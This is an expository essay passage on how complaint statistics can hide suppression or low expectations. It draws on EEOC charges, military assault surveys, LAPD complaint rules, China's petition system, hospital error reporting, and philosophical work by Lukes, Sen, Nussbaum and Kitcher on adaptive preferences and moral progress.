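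The number of new discrimination charges filed with the EEOC fell from nearly 100,000 in fiscal year 2011 to about 61,000 in 2021, then rose to about 88,500 in 2024. These totals don't show whether American workplaces became much fairer for ten years and then got worse, because the pandemic, changes in the economy and the way the EEOC takes in complaints could all have affected them. Around half of recent charges allege retaliation, which has been the most common allegation for more than a decade.

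An employer with several retaliation charges may be less intimidating than one with none. To file a retaliation charge, a person has to complain, suffer for it, and then complain again. If an employer frightens everyone into silence at the start, nobody files a charge of harassment or of retaliation.

### How the US military counts sexual assault

The Department of Defense can interpret its complaint figures better because it also runs a confidential survey every couple of years. It uses the survey to estimate how many service members were sexually assaulted in the past year, and compares that estimate with the number who made an official report.

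| Fiscal year | Estimated number assaulted | Number who reported | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 26,000 | about 2,800 | 11% |
| 2016 | about 14,900 | about 4,800 | 32% |
| 2021 | about 35,900 | about 7,300 | 20% |
| 2023 | about 29,000 | about 7,300 | 25% |

The department changed the survey's questions between 2012 and 2016 and again before 2021, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Between those two years, the number of reports barely changed, while the estimated number of victims fell by about a fifth. The flat count hid what appears to have been an improvement, whereas the flat count of reported crime under Secure Communities hid a deterioration.

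The earlier rows suggest a similar but larger divergence, although the new questions make the comparison rough. Reports rose by about 70% between 2012 and 2016, while the estimated number of victims fell by more than 40%. Someone who saw only the reports would have thought the problem was getting much worse.

The department says it wants the number of assaults to fall and the share of victims who report them to rise. Since 2005 it has let victims make a "restricted" report, which gives them medical care and counselling without telling their commander or starting a criminal investigation. This removes one reason for silence, because many victims fear how their unit would react. In surveys in 2012 and 2014, about 62% of women who had reported an assault said they had experienced some form of retaliation, most often from their peers.

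Fewer than one in five service members answer the survey, and statisticians can adjust for rank, sex and age but not for everything that affects a victim's willingness to respond. The survey also doesn't run every year. In 2024, total reports, including those from civilians, fell by about 4%, from 8,515 to 8,195. There was no survey for that year, so the fall could mean fewer assaults or less trust in the system.

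### The Los Angeles police after 1998

People accused of misconduct can also change their behavior when complaints become more dangerous to them. In the late 1990s, investigators discovered that officers in an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area of Los Angeles had committed serious crimes, including stealing cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began sending every complaint from the public to its internal investigators.

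The new rule had consequences for officers. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, then dismissed 60 in 1998. An officer with an open complaint couldn't be promoted or transferred, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) found that officers responded by avoiding people. The title is the officers' name for driving past trouble instead of stopping. Arrests per recorded crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer choosing to get out of the car, fell by 44% by 2001. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and had no such reform, made about as many arrests per crime as before. In a 2003 survey, more than 90% of LAPD officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being "proactive on the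 street".

Total complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, presumably because people had more reason to think that someone would read them. So the department as a whole didn't get a misleadingly low figure by doing less. But an individual officer who stopped fewer people could expect fewer complaints, and if every officer in a small station did the same, the station's figures might look excellent.

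Police inaction is hard to detect from complaints because the people it harms, unlike a man punched by an officer, seldom know about it. A burglary victim whose case the police never properly investigate may assume that they tried and failed, since they solve only about a fifth of serious crimes. Over three months in early 2005, the LAPD upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, of which only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Prendergast therefore argues that reformers who make it easier for suspects to complain should also give crime victims more influence, for example by having someone check a random sample of unsolved cases.

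The fall in arrests may have been partly good for the city, if officers had been making some of the earlier arrests through illegal force. But between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in the LAPD's area while they were unchanged in the sheriff's. Over the next three years, homicides in the LAPD's area fell by 30%. Prendergast thinks the withdrawal from policing contributed to the rise, though he cautions that homicide trends in the two areas had already differed beforehand.

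The second half of the story is a clearer example of a false sign of progress. In November 2002, with thousands of complaints awaiting a decision, the LAPD quietly allowed commanding officers to dismiss those they considered frivolous. The number of complaints the department upheld fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005, although the public still made more than 5,000 a year. Decisions on old cases probably inflated the 2002 figure, which may explain some of the drop, but later results suggest that the department had become very hard to persuade. Between 2007 and 2009 it upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling and 36 of 2,869 complaints of unauthorised force.

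Over the same period, officers returned to active policing. Arrests recovered, street stops rose by 70%, and the use of force per crime rose by 35%. We would expect more force when officers stop more people, so the increase doesn't prove that they behaved worse in each encounter. But anyone who judged the LAPD by upheld complaints would have concluded that misconduct had fallen by more than half, when the main change was in who decided whether a complaint counted.

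### China's petition targets

In Los Angeles, officers mostly feared for their own careers. Chinese local leaders had to worry about complaints from anyone in their area, because their superiors judged them partly by how many people there petitioned higher authorities.

China's petition system, *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), lets people take grievances such as land seizures, unpaid wages or police abuse to special offices at every level of government. Someone who gets no help in the county can try the province and then Beijing. In *Xinfang* (2006), the legal scholar Carl Minzner explains that higher officials used petitions to learn about trouble in the provinces and to discipline local leaders. Large group petitions and visits to Beijing counted most heavily against a locality, and a leader with too many could lose a bonus or a promotion.

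Minzner argues that this encouraged bad behaviour on both sides. Petitioners learned that a polite letter did little and that a large, disruptive group in the capital might frighten local leaders into action. Local leaders could avoid the penalty by resolving the grievance, but it was often easier to stop petitioners from reaching the capital. Many grievances concerned the leaders' own conduct, or land sales on which the local budget depended, so redress could be expensive as well as embarrassing.

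Local governments sent employees to Beijing to find petitioners and bring them home before they could register a complaint. Human Rights Watch described in *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) how some petitioners were held in "black jails", unofficial detention sites in hostels, nursing homes and similar buildings, where guards took their phones and sometimes beat them. In 2010 the Beijing police investigated Anyuanding, a private security company that had been detaining petitioners for local governments. Chinese media reported that some localities paid petition officials to remove cases from the register. In the complaint model, interception lowered the voice rate and the bribes lowered the recording rate, while the detentions added new wrongs.

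All of this could happen without the central government wanting petitioners beaten. As with the mayor's promise to halve complaints in the imaginary city, the number fell whether local leaders dealt with grievances or locked people up, and officials in Beijing could not easily see which had happened.

In 2013 Chinese media reported that the national petition bureau had stopped ranking provinces by the number of "abnormal" petitions, which mostly meant visits to places in Beijing where petitioners were not supposed to go. The government also expanded online petitioning, and from May 2014 central offices stopped accepting most petitions from people who had bypassed the local authority responsible for their case. That rule may have spared some people a useless journey, but it also sent them back to the officials they were complaining about. It would have reduced the number of petitions in Beijing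 even if no grievance had been resolved.

Local leaders were still evaluated on petition work after the rankings ended. National regulations in force since May 2022 require Party committees and governments to assess this work every year, with an emphasis on resolving cases promptly, lawfully and where they arise, and the results are used in evaluating leading officials. Rights groups have continued to report that petitioners are intercepted and detained, particularly before major political meetings in Beijing.

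A target for resolved cases is better than a target for few petitions, because it rewards officials for redress instead of silence. But its value depends on who decides that a case is resolved. If the county can close a case by getting the petitioner's signature, it has a reason to press the petitioner to sign. A family that has signed a promise to stop petitioning may be no better off than a family that never reached Beijing.

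### Hospitals that report more errors

Hospital managers have faced the same problem when well-run units record more errors. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units of two American hospitals, expecting units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that units with better scores on a staff survey had higher rates of detected errors. Rates differed between units by as much as a factor of ten.

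Edmondson suspected that the better units weren't making more mistakes but were more willing to discuss them. She sent a research assistant to observe the units and interview staff without telling him the error rates or the survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people could talk about mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the most open units, nurses said that mistakes were normal and important to report. In the least open units, they described being blamed or made to feel like children.

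Her result gives a reason not to reward units for low error counts, since a manager could get a low count by humiliating anyone who admits a mistake. But she studied only eight units and had no independent measure of how many errors each one actually made. She could show that more open units tended to detect more errors, but not that they were safer.

Larger studies have only partly filled that gap. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals that reported more safety incidents to a national database tended to have staff who took a more positive view of how their hospital handled errors. This fits Edmondson's explanation, but the study found no link between reporting rates and death rates. Howell and colleagues (2015), who analysed almost six million English reports from about ten years, also found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality or its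 patients' satisfaction. Hospital death rates are a crude measure of safety, because most patients who die would have died even with perfect care, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. Still, these results don't support treating a high reporting rate as proof that a hospital is safe.

Incident reports also miss most of the harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of patients' medical records, and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought they should report the event. They might, for example, have seen a known side effect of a drug as bad luck. With so many events unreported, a modest change in what nurses regard as an error could affect the number of reports more than a large change in the number of errors.

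### When a fall is good news

The kind of complaint that disappears can be a clue to why complaints fell. Suppose two hospital wards each received 500 error reports last year and 300 this year. Error reports can include near misses, which are mistakes that someone caught before they hurt a patient.

| Ward | Reports of harm | Reports of near misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wards last year | 50 | 450 | 500 |
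| Ward A this year | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Ward B this year | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Ward A has probably become safer, because serious harm to a patient is harder to leave unreported. In Ward B only reports of near misses have fallen, and a nurse who fears blame can easily keep a near miss to herself. But staff in Ward A may have begun to conceal injuries too, so a review of medical records would be a useful check.

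It also helps to know what changed just before the fall. If an employer replaces a dangerous machine and complaints about it stop, while workers still complain freely about the canteen, the replacement probably solved the problem. A real improvement is less likely if complaints about everything drop in the month after a manager fires a whistleblower. The amount of activity matters too. If complaints against a police force halve, that is better evidence of improvement when officers answer as many calls and investigate as many burglaries as before than when they stay in their cars.

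A rise in complaints is most likely to be good news when it follows a change that made complaining safer or more useful, and when it comes mainly from people who used to keep quiet. The extra reports from Hispanic residents of Dallas and from the military between 2012 and 2016 both fit this description. But managers can abuse this argument as easily as officials abuse a low count. A hospital whose reports of serious injury double can't attribute the increase to openness without some evidence that injuries did not double as well.

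## What if people have stopped expecting better?

Some wrongs produce few complaints even though nobody threatens the victims or tampers with the records. A woman who does heavier work than the men beside her for less pay may think this is normal (a low f in the complaint model), or she may resent her pay but think protest is useless (a low v). In both cases, an investigator looking for arrests or missing files might find none.

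### Three dimensions of power

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can cause this kind of quiet. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Lukes (2012) compares his theory with the earlier ones he wanted to improve on.

The most visible form of power over people is winning open disputes with them. The political scientist Robert Dahl looked for this kind of power in New Haven, Connecticut, by checking whose preferences prevailed on the city's main issues. Different groups won on different issues, so in 1961 he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

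Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that Dahl had looked only at issues somebody had managed to raise. Powerful people can also control the agenda, for instance by censoring critics or manipulating procedures so that a grievance never gets a hearing. The people they exclude still have the grievance, and a researcher who talks to them may discover it.

Lukes added a third dimension of power, in which the powerful shape what people believe and want, so that no grievance forms. They may do this unintentionally. People can come to see their low place in society as natural, unchangeable or even good for them. In the complaint model, agenda control lowers v and r, and shaping people's wants lowers f.

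One of Lukes's main examples in 1974 was the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, without much lobbying. A count of disputes about smoke in the late 1940s would probably have made Gary's problem look smaller than East Chicago's.

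It is hard to know when people have stopped expecting better. Bachrach and Baratz argued that if researchers can find no grievance, open or hidden, they cannot tell empirically whether a consensus is genuine or produced by power. Lukes suggested watching what people do when control over them weakens or they get a chance to leave. He mentioned low-caste Hindus who converted to other religions, which they would have had little reason to do if they fully accepted their place in the caste hierarchy.

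### A quiet valley in Appalachia

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa applied these ideas to the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. According to Facing South's *In Appalachia*, one London company, the American Association, owned about 85% of the land there. More than 2.2 million tons of coal left its land each year, and the royalties went to London. Gaventa wanted to know why the valley's many poor residents seemed to accept this arrangement.

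Gaventa argued, largely from history, against the idea that they had consented to it. Miners in the area had protested between 1929 and 1933, until their opponents put the protest down, so the later quiet followed a defeat. He also studied local voting, the issues that never entered local politics and a reform campaign inside the miners' union. On his account, people who keep losing stop trying, and then get little practice in working out what they want. After a generation or two, it can be hard to say whether they are afraid, resigned or persuaded.

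If he was right, a place may be quiet because of repression that happened forty years earlier. Someone who checked for suppression only in the years covered by the complaint count would miss it.

Later events give his argument some support. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (Gaventa, 2018) describes two large organisations that grew from small groups in communities under tight corporate control. Both emerged from activists' research into who owned the land, and they fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. If residents had been content with that ownership, learning the details should not have mobilised them. But most of the mining jobs have also gone, so people may have had less to lose by offending the company.

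### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people's wants can shrink without anyone shaping them. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that a person unconsciously forms to fit what she can get. Elster distinguishes it from deliberate self-discipline, such as a Stoic's effort to want less, and from learning. Someone who moves from the city to the country may learn that she prefers it, and she would then stay even if she could go back. If her preference was adaptive, it should reverse once she can live in the city again.

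Elster also doubted that rulers can reliably create desires in their subjects. Rulers benefit when people resign themselves to their position, but that does not show that rulers caused the resignation, since people have their own reasons to avoid constant frustration.

The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise any measure of well-being based on happiness or satisfied desires. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, may not know that society could change, or may have given up hope. Taking pleasure in small mercies then makes sense because it saves them from disappointment. He warns against treating a lack of protest as evidence of equality. He proposes looking at people's capabilities, which are the things they can do or be, such as reading or being well nourished, because an underfed woman is worse off even if she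 doesn't think of herself as underfed.

Sen also argues that someone who gives little weight to her own interests tends to get a worse deal. He starts from John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have if they failed to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a husband and wife can share 100 units of food, and each would have only 20 if they separated. If s is the wife's share, they maximise:

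(s − 20) × (80 − s)

This gives each of them 50. Now suppose the wife judges her own interest partly by her husband's share, giving it a quarter of the weight and her own share three-quarters. Her perceived gain is 0.75s + 0.25(100 − s) − 20, which simplifies to 0.5s + 5, so the couple maximise:

(0.5s + 5) × (80 − s)

The wife now gets 35. Sen gives no exact formula of his own and claims only that the effect runs in this direction. If he is right, a lower f can raise W, because people who feel wronged less often are then treated worse.

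### The widows near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Martha Nussbaum repeats Sen's account of them in a passage reproduced in Pomona College course notes. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. An official who gave help according to these answers would have helped a share of widowers about eighteen times as large as the share of widows.

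This striking example proves less than people sometimes suppose. It compares the widows' answers with what was generally true of widows, not with medical examinations of the same women. The widowers may have been older on average, since young widowers could remarry much more easily than young widows. If male relatives answered for some of the women, the figures partly reflect the men's opinions. The Pomona notes add that the widows might have understood their needs but had other priorities.

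The pattern has not held everywhere since. Agrawal and Keshri (2014), in *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, used a 2004 national survey and found illness to be 13% more prevalent among older widows than among older widowers. The two surveys cover very different populations sixty years apart, so this does not refute Sen, but it does suggest that Indian widows do not always under-report illness so drastically.

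Researchers have since compared self-reports with other evidence on the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, found that self-reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease compared with diagnostic tests. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people probably didn't know they were ill, which is different from having low expectations. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, come closer to Sen's question. They used objective indicators of disability and ill health to test whether elderly people in similar health rated it differently, and found that region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. People in Kerala also report much more illness than the Indian average, and people in Bihar much less,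 although Kerala has long had one of the highest life expectancies in the country.

Self-reports are still informative. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini, who found that people's ratings of their own health helped predict mortality in the great majority of studies. Self-reports are least trustworthy for comparing groups with different expectations, such as widows and widowers in 1944.

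### Hidden dissent

The political scientist James Scott thought scholars had been too quick to believe that victims were contented. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which draws on studies of slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons, he argued that people under domination usually understand their position well, but act out consent because they have to and speak differently among themselves. On this view, most apparent acceptance is preference falsification. Scott retells the story of Aggy, an enslaved cook in Virginia whose master had beaten her daughter. She kept quiet in front of him, but once alone with the family's governess, she predicted a day of vengeance on white people.

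Scott distinguished two claims that writers often confuse. The first is that subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, which is close to what Kitcher calls false consciousness. The second is that they merely think their position is inevitable. Scott rejected the first and found the second more plausible but still usually wrong. He pointed out that slaves and peasants have often rebelled with almost no chance of winning, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought change was impossible. He allowed for exceptions where subordinates can expect to hold power one day, as the young do in societies ruled by elders, or where the authorities isolate people and watch them so closely that they can't talk to one another.

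He criticised Gaventa's book on these grounds. Gaventa later called this one of the most useful critiques the book received, and he accepts that he may have underestimated resistance that people hid from researchers like him. The valley also shows why one indicator is not enough. In 2016 Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in its four counties, and commentators wrote about the area's conservatism, while local groups kept organising against corporate control of the land.

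Private conduct could help separate hidden dissent from real acceptance. Jokes, songs, petty theft from the landlord and slow work suggest that people have not accepted their position. Finding none of these is weaker evidence that they have, because they may not trust the researcher enough to reveal them. The speed at which complaints appear is also evidence. Workers who start complaining the week after a brutal foreman leaves probably felt wronged all along, but if they start only after months of meetings with workers from better factories, their expectations have probably changed.

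An example in Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* looks more like changed expectations. She met severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, so the programme would have counted as a failure on a friction metric.

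Scott could reply that Nussbaum learned about the women's earlier feelings only after the programme. Perhaps they had always minded the dirty water but had seen no point in telling officials. The programme gave them new information and probably also some hope that protest would work.

### Who decides that contentment is false?

Anyone who says that a contented person has been wronged risks putting her own values in place of that person's. The theory can also become impossible to refute. If women complain about their marriages, the observer concludes that men oppress them, and if they say they are happy, she concludes that the oppression goes deeper. A government could use the same reasoning to dismiss its critics as misled about their real interests.

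Nussbaum takes this charge seriously. She tries to find a position between basing political principles entirely on existing preferences, which would leave nobody able to criticise an injustice that its victims accept, and ignoring what people want, which would discard what they have learned from their own lives. She illustrates the problem with two Indian women. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her, and seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Jayamma earned less than men for heavier work at a brick kiln, and apparently had no sense that this was wrong.

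Nussbaum replies that governments should aim to provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. A state can ensure that everyone has enough to eat without stopping anyone from fasting for religious reasons. She adds that liberal thinkers such as Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill also held that injustice and habit distort what people want, so the idea is not inherently authoritarian. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

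She admits that this only partly avoids paternalism, because her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted. The Pomona notes raise the opposite problem, that people with distorted preferences who are free not to use a capability may leave it unused for the same reasons as before. Approval after a reform isn't conclusive either, since people can adapt to the reform as they adapted to what came before it. But it is better evidence than approval beforehand, because the women had by then lived both with and without the reform.

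Defenders of preference-based theories can answer more simply that Jayamma may have wanted equal pay all along and accepted less because nobody offered her more. If so, an employer who paid her more would give her what she already wanted, and no one would have to overrule her preferences.

Serene Khader gives a different reply in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they could not think for themselves, since many are making reasonable trade-offs. A wife who eats last may be protecting her husband's goodwill because her children's schooling depends on it. For Khader, outsiders should worry about a preference when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably not have formed it in better ones. Outsiders who suspect such a preference should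 check by discussing it with the people concerned, who also help decide what to change.

Khader still relies on an idea of what a flourishing life requires, although she wants it to be minimal and acceptable across cultures. This is less of a problem for hunger or dirty water than for religious dress or the division of housework, because an observer can discount people's contentment with dirty water while imposing very little of her own morality.

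### What a survey could tell apart

Suppose four women who work at brick kilns all tell an interviewer they are satisfied with their pay. They would get the same score on a survey with only that question, even though their situations may be very different.

| State | "Is women's pay fair here?" | "Could it change?" | "Would you want the men's wage?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, after the kiln raised women's pay to the men's rate | Yes | It already has | She earns it |
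| Hopelessness | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptance of an unjust norm | Yes, men should earn more | She has never thought about it | Perhaps not |
| Hidden dissent | Yes to the interviewer, no to her friends | It depends on whom she can trust | Yes, if she can say so safely |

Hopelessness is the easiest of these to detect where people can speak safely, because a woman who has lost hope still knows she has a grievance. The interviewer only has to ask whether she thinks her situation is fair and likely to change, as well as whether she is satisfied. These questions would probably have revealed Vasanti's unhappiness during her marriage, since she already thought the abuse was bad. Hidden dissent is harder to detect, but privacy and list experiments can reveal some of it.

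A woman who accepts an unjust norm gives a sincere answer, so asking her in private won't produce a different one. But researchers can check whether she is judging by a low standard. In a 2004 study, Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, then asked them to rate several imaginary people with more or less influence. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seventy years. When the researchers adjusted for how respondents had rated the imaginary people, the Mexicans had more say.

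At the kilns, an interviewer could describe one imaginary worker on the women's wage and another on the men's, and ask how well each is paid. Researchers could also tell a random half of the women about a kiln with equal pay, then compare how the two halves judge their own wages. If the answers differ, the women's satisfaction depended partly on not knowing about an alternative. If they don't, the women may have considered the norm and accepted it, or they may be too used to it for one piece of news to change their view. Wage records would show that the women earn less for heavier work, but calling that unjust still requires a moral judgement.

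## Can a pragmatist theory rule out suppression?

If moral progress consists in overcoming the problems people live with, and a problem exists because somebody resents something, then removing the resentment seems to remove the problem. A government could apparently make moral progress by wearing people down until they stopped resenting how it treated them.

This objection has real force only for people who have stopped feeling wronged, such as the younger residents of the imaginary city who regard beatings at the station as normal. Suppose officers beat a man and then threaten him. He stops complaining, but he still resents the beating, so he still has a problem. The residents whom the council drove out of the city probably resent it more than ever.

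Kitcher can also resist the objection because the first principle in the list that Kellogg reprints makes resentment enough for a situation to be a candidate problem, but doesn't require it. A society in which nobody resents anything could therefore still have moral problems.

### Kitcher's safeguards

Kitcher's test of progress is whether an informed and sympathetic conversation among everyone affected would endorse a change, so quiet alone doesn't prove progress. The conversation has to include people with a stake in the old situation as well as the new one, which matters a great deal in cases of expulsion. If the council demolishes a district and everyone left in the city is content, their approval isn't enough, because the former residents had a stake in the city as it was. The change must also last through an indefinite series of later conversations. An arrangement that survives only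 because people are afraid to question it would presumably fail once they could speak freely.

Kitcher recognises two obstacles to such a conversation. One is exclusion, in which the community ignores some people's complaints. Communities often justify this by citing the kind of people who are complaining. Kellogg recalls men who argued that women were too delicate to vote. When officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, and nine male justices ruled against her. Under Kitcher's eleventh principle, people who use claims about a group's proper place as a reason not to sympathise with its members must hold a separate inquiry into whether those claims are true.

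The other obstacle is false consciousness. It occurs when a community's moral rules reserve some ways of life for one group, and at least some members of another group who could flourish in those ways of life accept that such lives are not for them. In the extreme case everyone agrees, and there are "no complaints". Kitcher's main example is the role of women. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (Lane, 2023) quotes him conceding that if women don't protest, sympathetic men "can understandably infer the permissibility of a patriarchal status quo". A conversation could therefore go wrong even if it excluded nobody and everyone in it was kind.

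His remedy is to review such restrictions periodically, whether or not anyone objects to them. Reviewers would set priorities by estimating how much suffering and confinement each restriction would be causing if the belief behind it were unwarranted. For example, a whole society might believe that women are unsuited to medicine. Women would clearly be losing a lot if that were wrong, so this belief should be near the top of the list.

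Reviewers would also need evidence, and people who have never seen an alternative can't provide much. Testini's (2024) review, *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*, reports that Kitcher's main tool for gathering it is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed for testing Victorian prejudices about the sexes. The society could open its medical schools to women and see how many apply, how well they do and whether they want to continue.

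The review is too narrow to cover every case of resignation. It concerns restrictions on the kinds of life open to a group, and a young man who regards police beatings as normal may face no such restriction. Kitcher could widen the review to include any treatment that people take for granted, but reviewers would then have far more to examine and would need some idea of which treatment was likely to be wrong.

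Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everyone in the conversation and requiring participants to be virtuous. A man whose ribs were broken in custody may have little sympathy for the officer who broke them. Turning him away would exclude one of the people who most need to be heard, but if he takes part, the conversation no longer meets Kitcher's standard of mutual sympathy. The sensible course is probably to let him in and demand less sympathy of him than of the officer, though this departs from the ideal of treating every participant alike.

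### A duty to look when nobody complains

Lane asks whether Kitcher's theory can justify the periodic review at all. He starts from John Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedure. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a good trial only makes the correct verdict more likely. In a fair lottery, nobody is the correct winner until the draw, and whoever wins is entitled to the prize because the draw was fair. Rawls called cases like the lottery "pure" procedural justice.

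Lane interprets Kitcher's theory as resembling the lottery. On this reading, a change counts as progress because the right sort of conversation would produce it and keep it, and there is no independent moral truth for the conversation to get right or wrong. This fits Kitcher's view that people do not discover moral truths, but it makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a society in which everyone accepts an unequal arrangement.

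People often accept such arrangements because of factual mistakes. They may believe that slavery is natural and inevitable, or that what benefits the ruling class benefits everyone. They may also think women can't benefit from education, in a society where women seem ignorant because nobody educates them. Kitcher's conversation requires the best available information, so it would correct these mistakes. Lane is more interested in people who have all the facts and still accept the arrangement.

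Lane argues that a reviewer can't show these people that their belief is mistaken by pointing to its bad origin. Women might accept a subordinate role, for example, because men controlled moral teaching for centuries. A woman could learn this history and say that she would have reached the same view in complete freedom. Someone who believed in independent moral truths could answer that centuries of male control were unlikely to lead anyone to them, but Kitcher can't say this. Condemning the way women acquired the belief doesn't help either, since people can condemn a cause without condemning its effect.

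This leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. He can accept that a society has no duty to improve where nobody complains, or he can appeal to a standard outside the conversation, such as women's right to the same choices as men, but then his theory is no longer purely procedural. Lane thinks there are good reasons to accept the first option. He thinks people almost always learn that something is morally wrong because somebody tells them, and that it would be silly to deliberate every so often just in case.

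If Lane is right about how people learn of wrongs, silencing complainants does even more damage, because it removes almost the only source of moral information. He does not excuse silencing, which he would treat as exclusion. But his view uncomfortably implies that keeping people quiet for long enough can remove the duty to reconsider an arrangement. Suppose a company crushes a miners' protest and the miners' grandchildren grow up thinking that nothing is wrong. If they accept the arrangement completely, then on Lane's view nobody has a duty to reconsider it, even though violence helped to produce the silence.

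Kitcher has a better reply than Lane allows. Lane asks for a reason to think that beliefs people form under domination will do worse in a fair conversation, and there may be one in the historical record. The women in Andhra Pradesh had apparently accepted a village without clean water, but they protested soon after a programme gave them new information. If acceptance of this kind often collapses once people know more and can speak freely, reviewers can predict that it would collapse in other cases too. They can base that prediction on evidence about how such conversations tend to go, without appealing to an independent moral truth. But the evidence comes from a limited set of cases, and people who study moral progress tend to choose cases in which acceptance did collapse. It can therefore justify a duty to investigate even where nobody has complained, but not a conclusion about what reviewers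 will find.

The second option may also require Kitcher to concede less than Lane suggests. Testini points out that a conversation based on sympathy and mutual respect seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to take part, which is itself a moral judgement. If so, the theory relied on a moral standard from the start. Kitcher could admit this and still do without a detailed picture of an ideal society.

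Lane finds another ambiguity in Kitcher's idea that humans invented morality because their sympathy was limited. Morality could have been meant to reduce the costs of the resulting conflicts or to widen people's sympathy for its own sake, and Lane argues that Kitcher treats these two aims as the same. A ruler who frightens everyone into good behaviour achieves some of the first aim but none of the second, because fear doesn't make people more responsive to one another. Testini attributes the second view to Kitcher, for whom progress mainly means improving a "responsiveness amplifier". Only that view gives Kitcher a reason to reject a peace that rests on fear.

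### Conversation and power

Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) includes comments by the philosophers Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. Kellogg quotes one of them as objecting that much moral progress has not been "a history of conversation at all, but a history of power". On this view, dominant groups used power against the people they oppressed, who eventually seized some of it. The objection is especially serious for suppression, because Kitcher's safeguards work only if a government talks with its critics, and a government that can lock them up has little reason to do so.

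Kitcher accepts that past reformers rarely got a fair hearing. Nobody invited the suffragists to an inclusive discussion, and he regards that as an error that later societies can correct. According to Justice Everywhere, he thinks that the great reforms were unnecessarily slow and that real people could use his method to do better. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he is describing how progress happened, but it doesn't explain why people who benefit from an injustice would adopt the method. Testini raises a related worry that people often know what is right but lack the will to do it.

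Kellogg thinks both sides leave something out. Those who stress power don't explain how powerless people seize anything, and those who stress conversation underestimate how firmly people hold to their habits. He argues that conflict can change what people want. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who helped patients to die and went to prison after a homicide conviction in 1999. Kellogg credits the case with moving the public argument beyond the question of whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. If he is right, a bitter public conflict helped people find terms on which they could begin to settle the issue, and counting such conflicts would not have shown that benefit.

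Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest pragmatist account of why conflict can improve moral thinking. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), she argues that power and social rank distort people's moral beliefs, and that standard philosophical arguments did little to correct this in the American debate over slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but defenders of slavery could accept the rule and deny that it required emancipation. Anderson concludes that powerful people won't really listen to claims from below while they can routinely get their way, so the oppressed have to resist openly and in large numbers. She calls these struggles "processes of contention" in an abstract published by Ohio State University.

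Like Kitcher, Anderson wants to identify progress without assuming that present beliefs are correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), she proposes judging a change by the process that led to it. If people changed their norms by reducing their biases or by trying out new ways of living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

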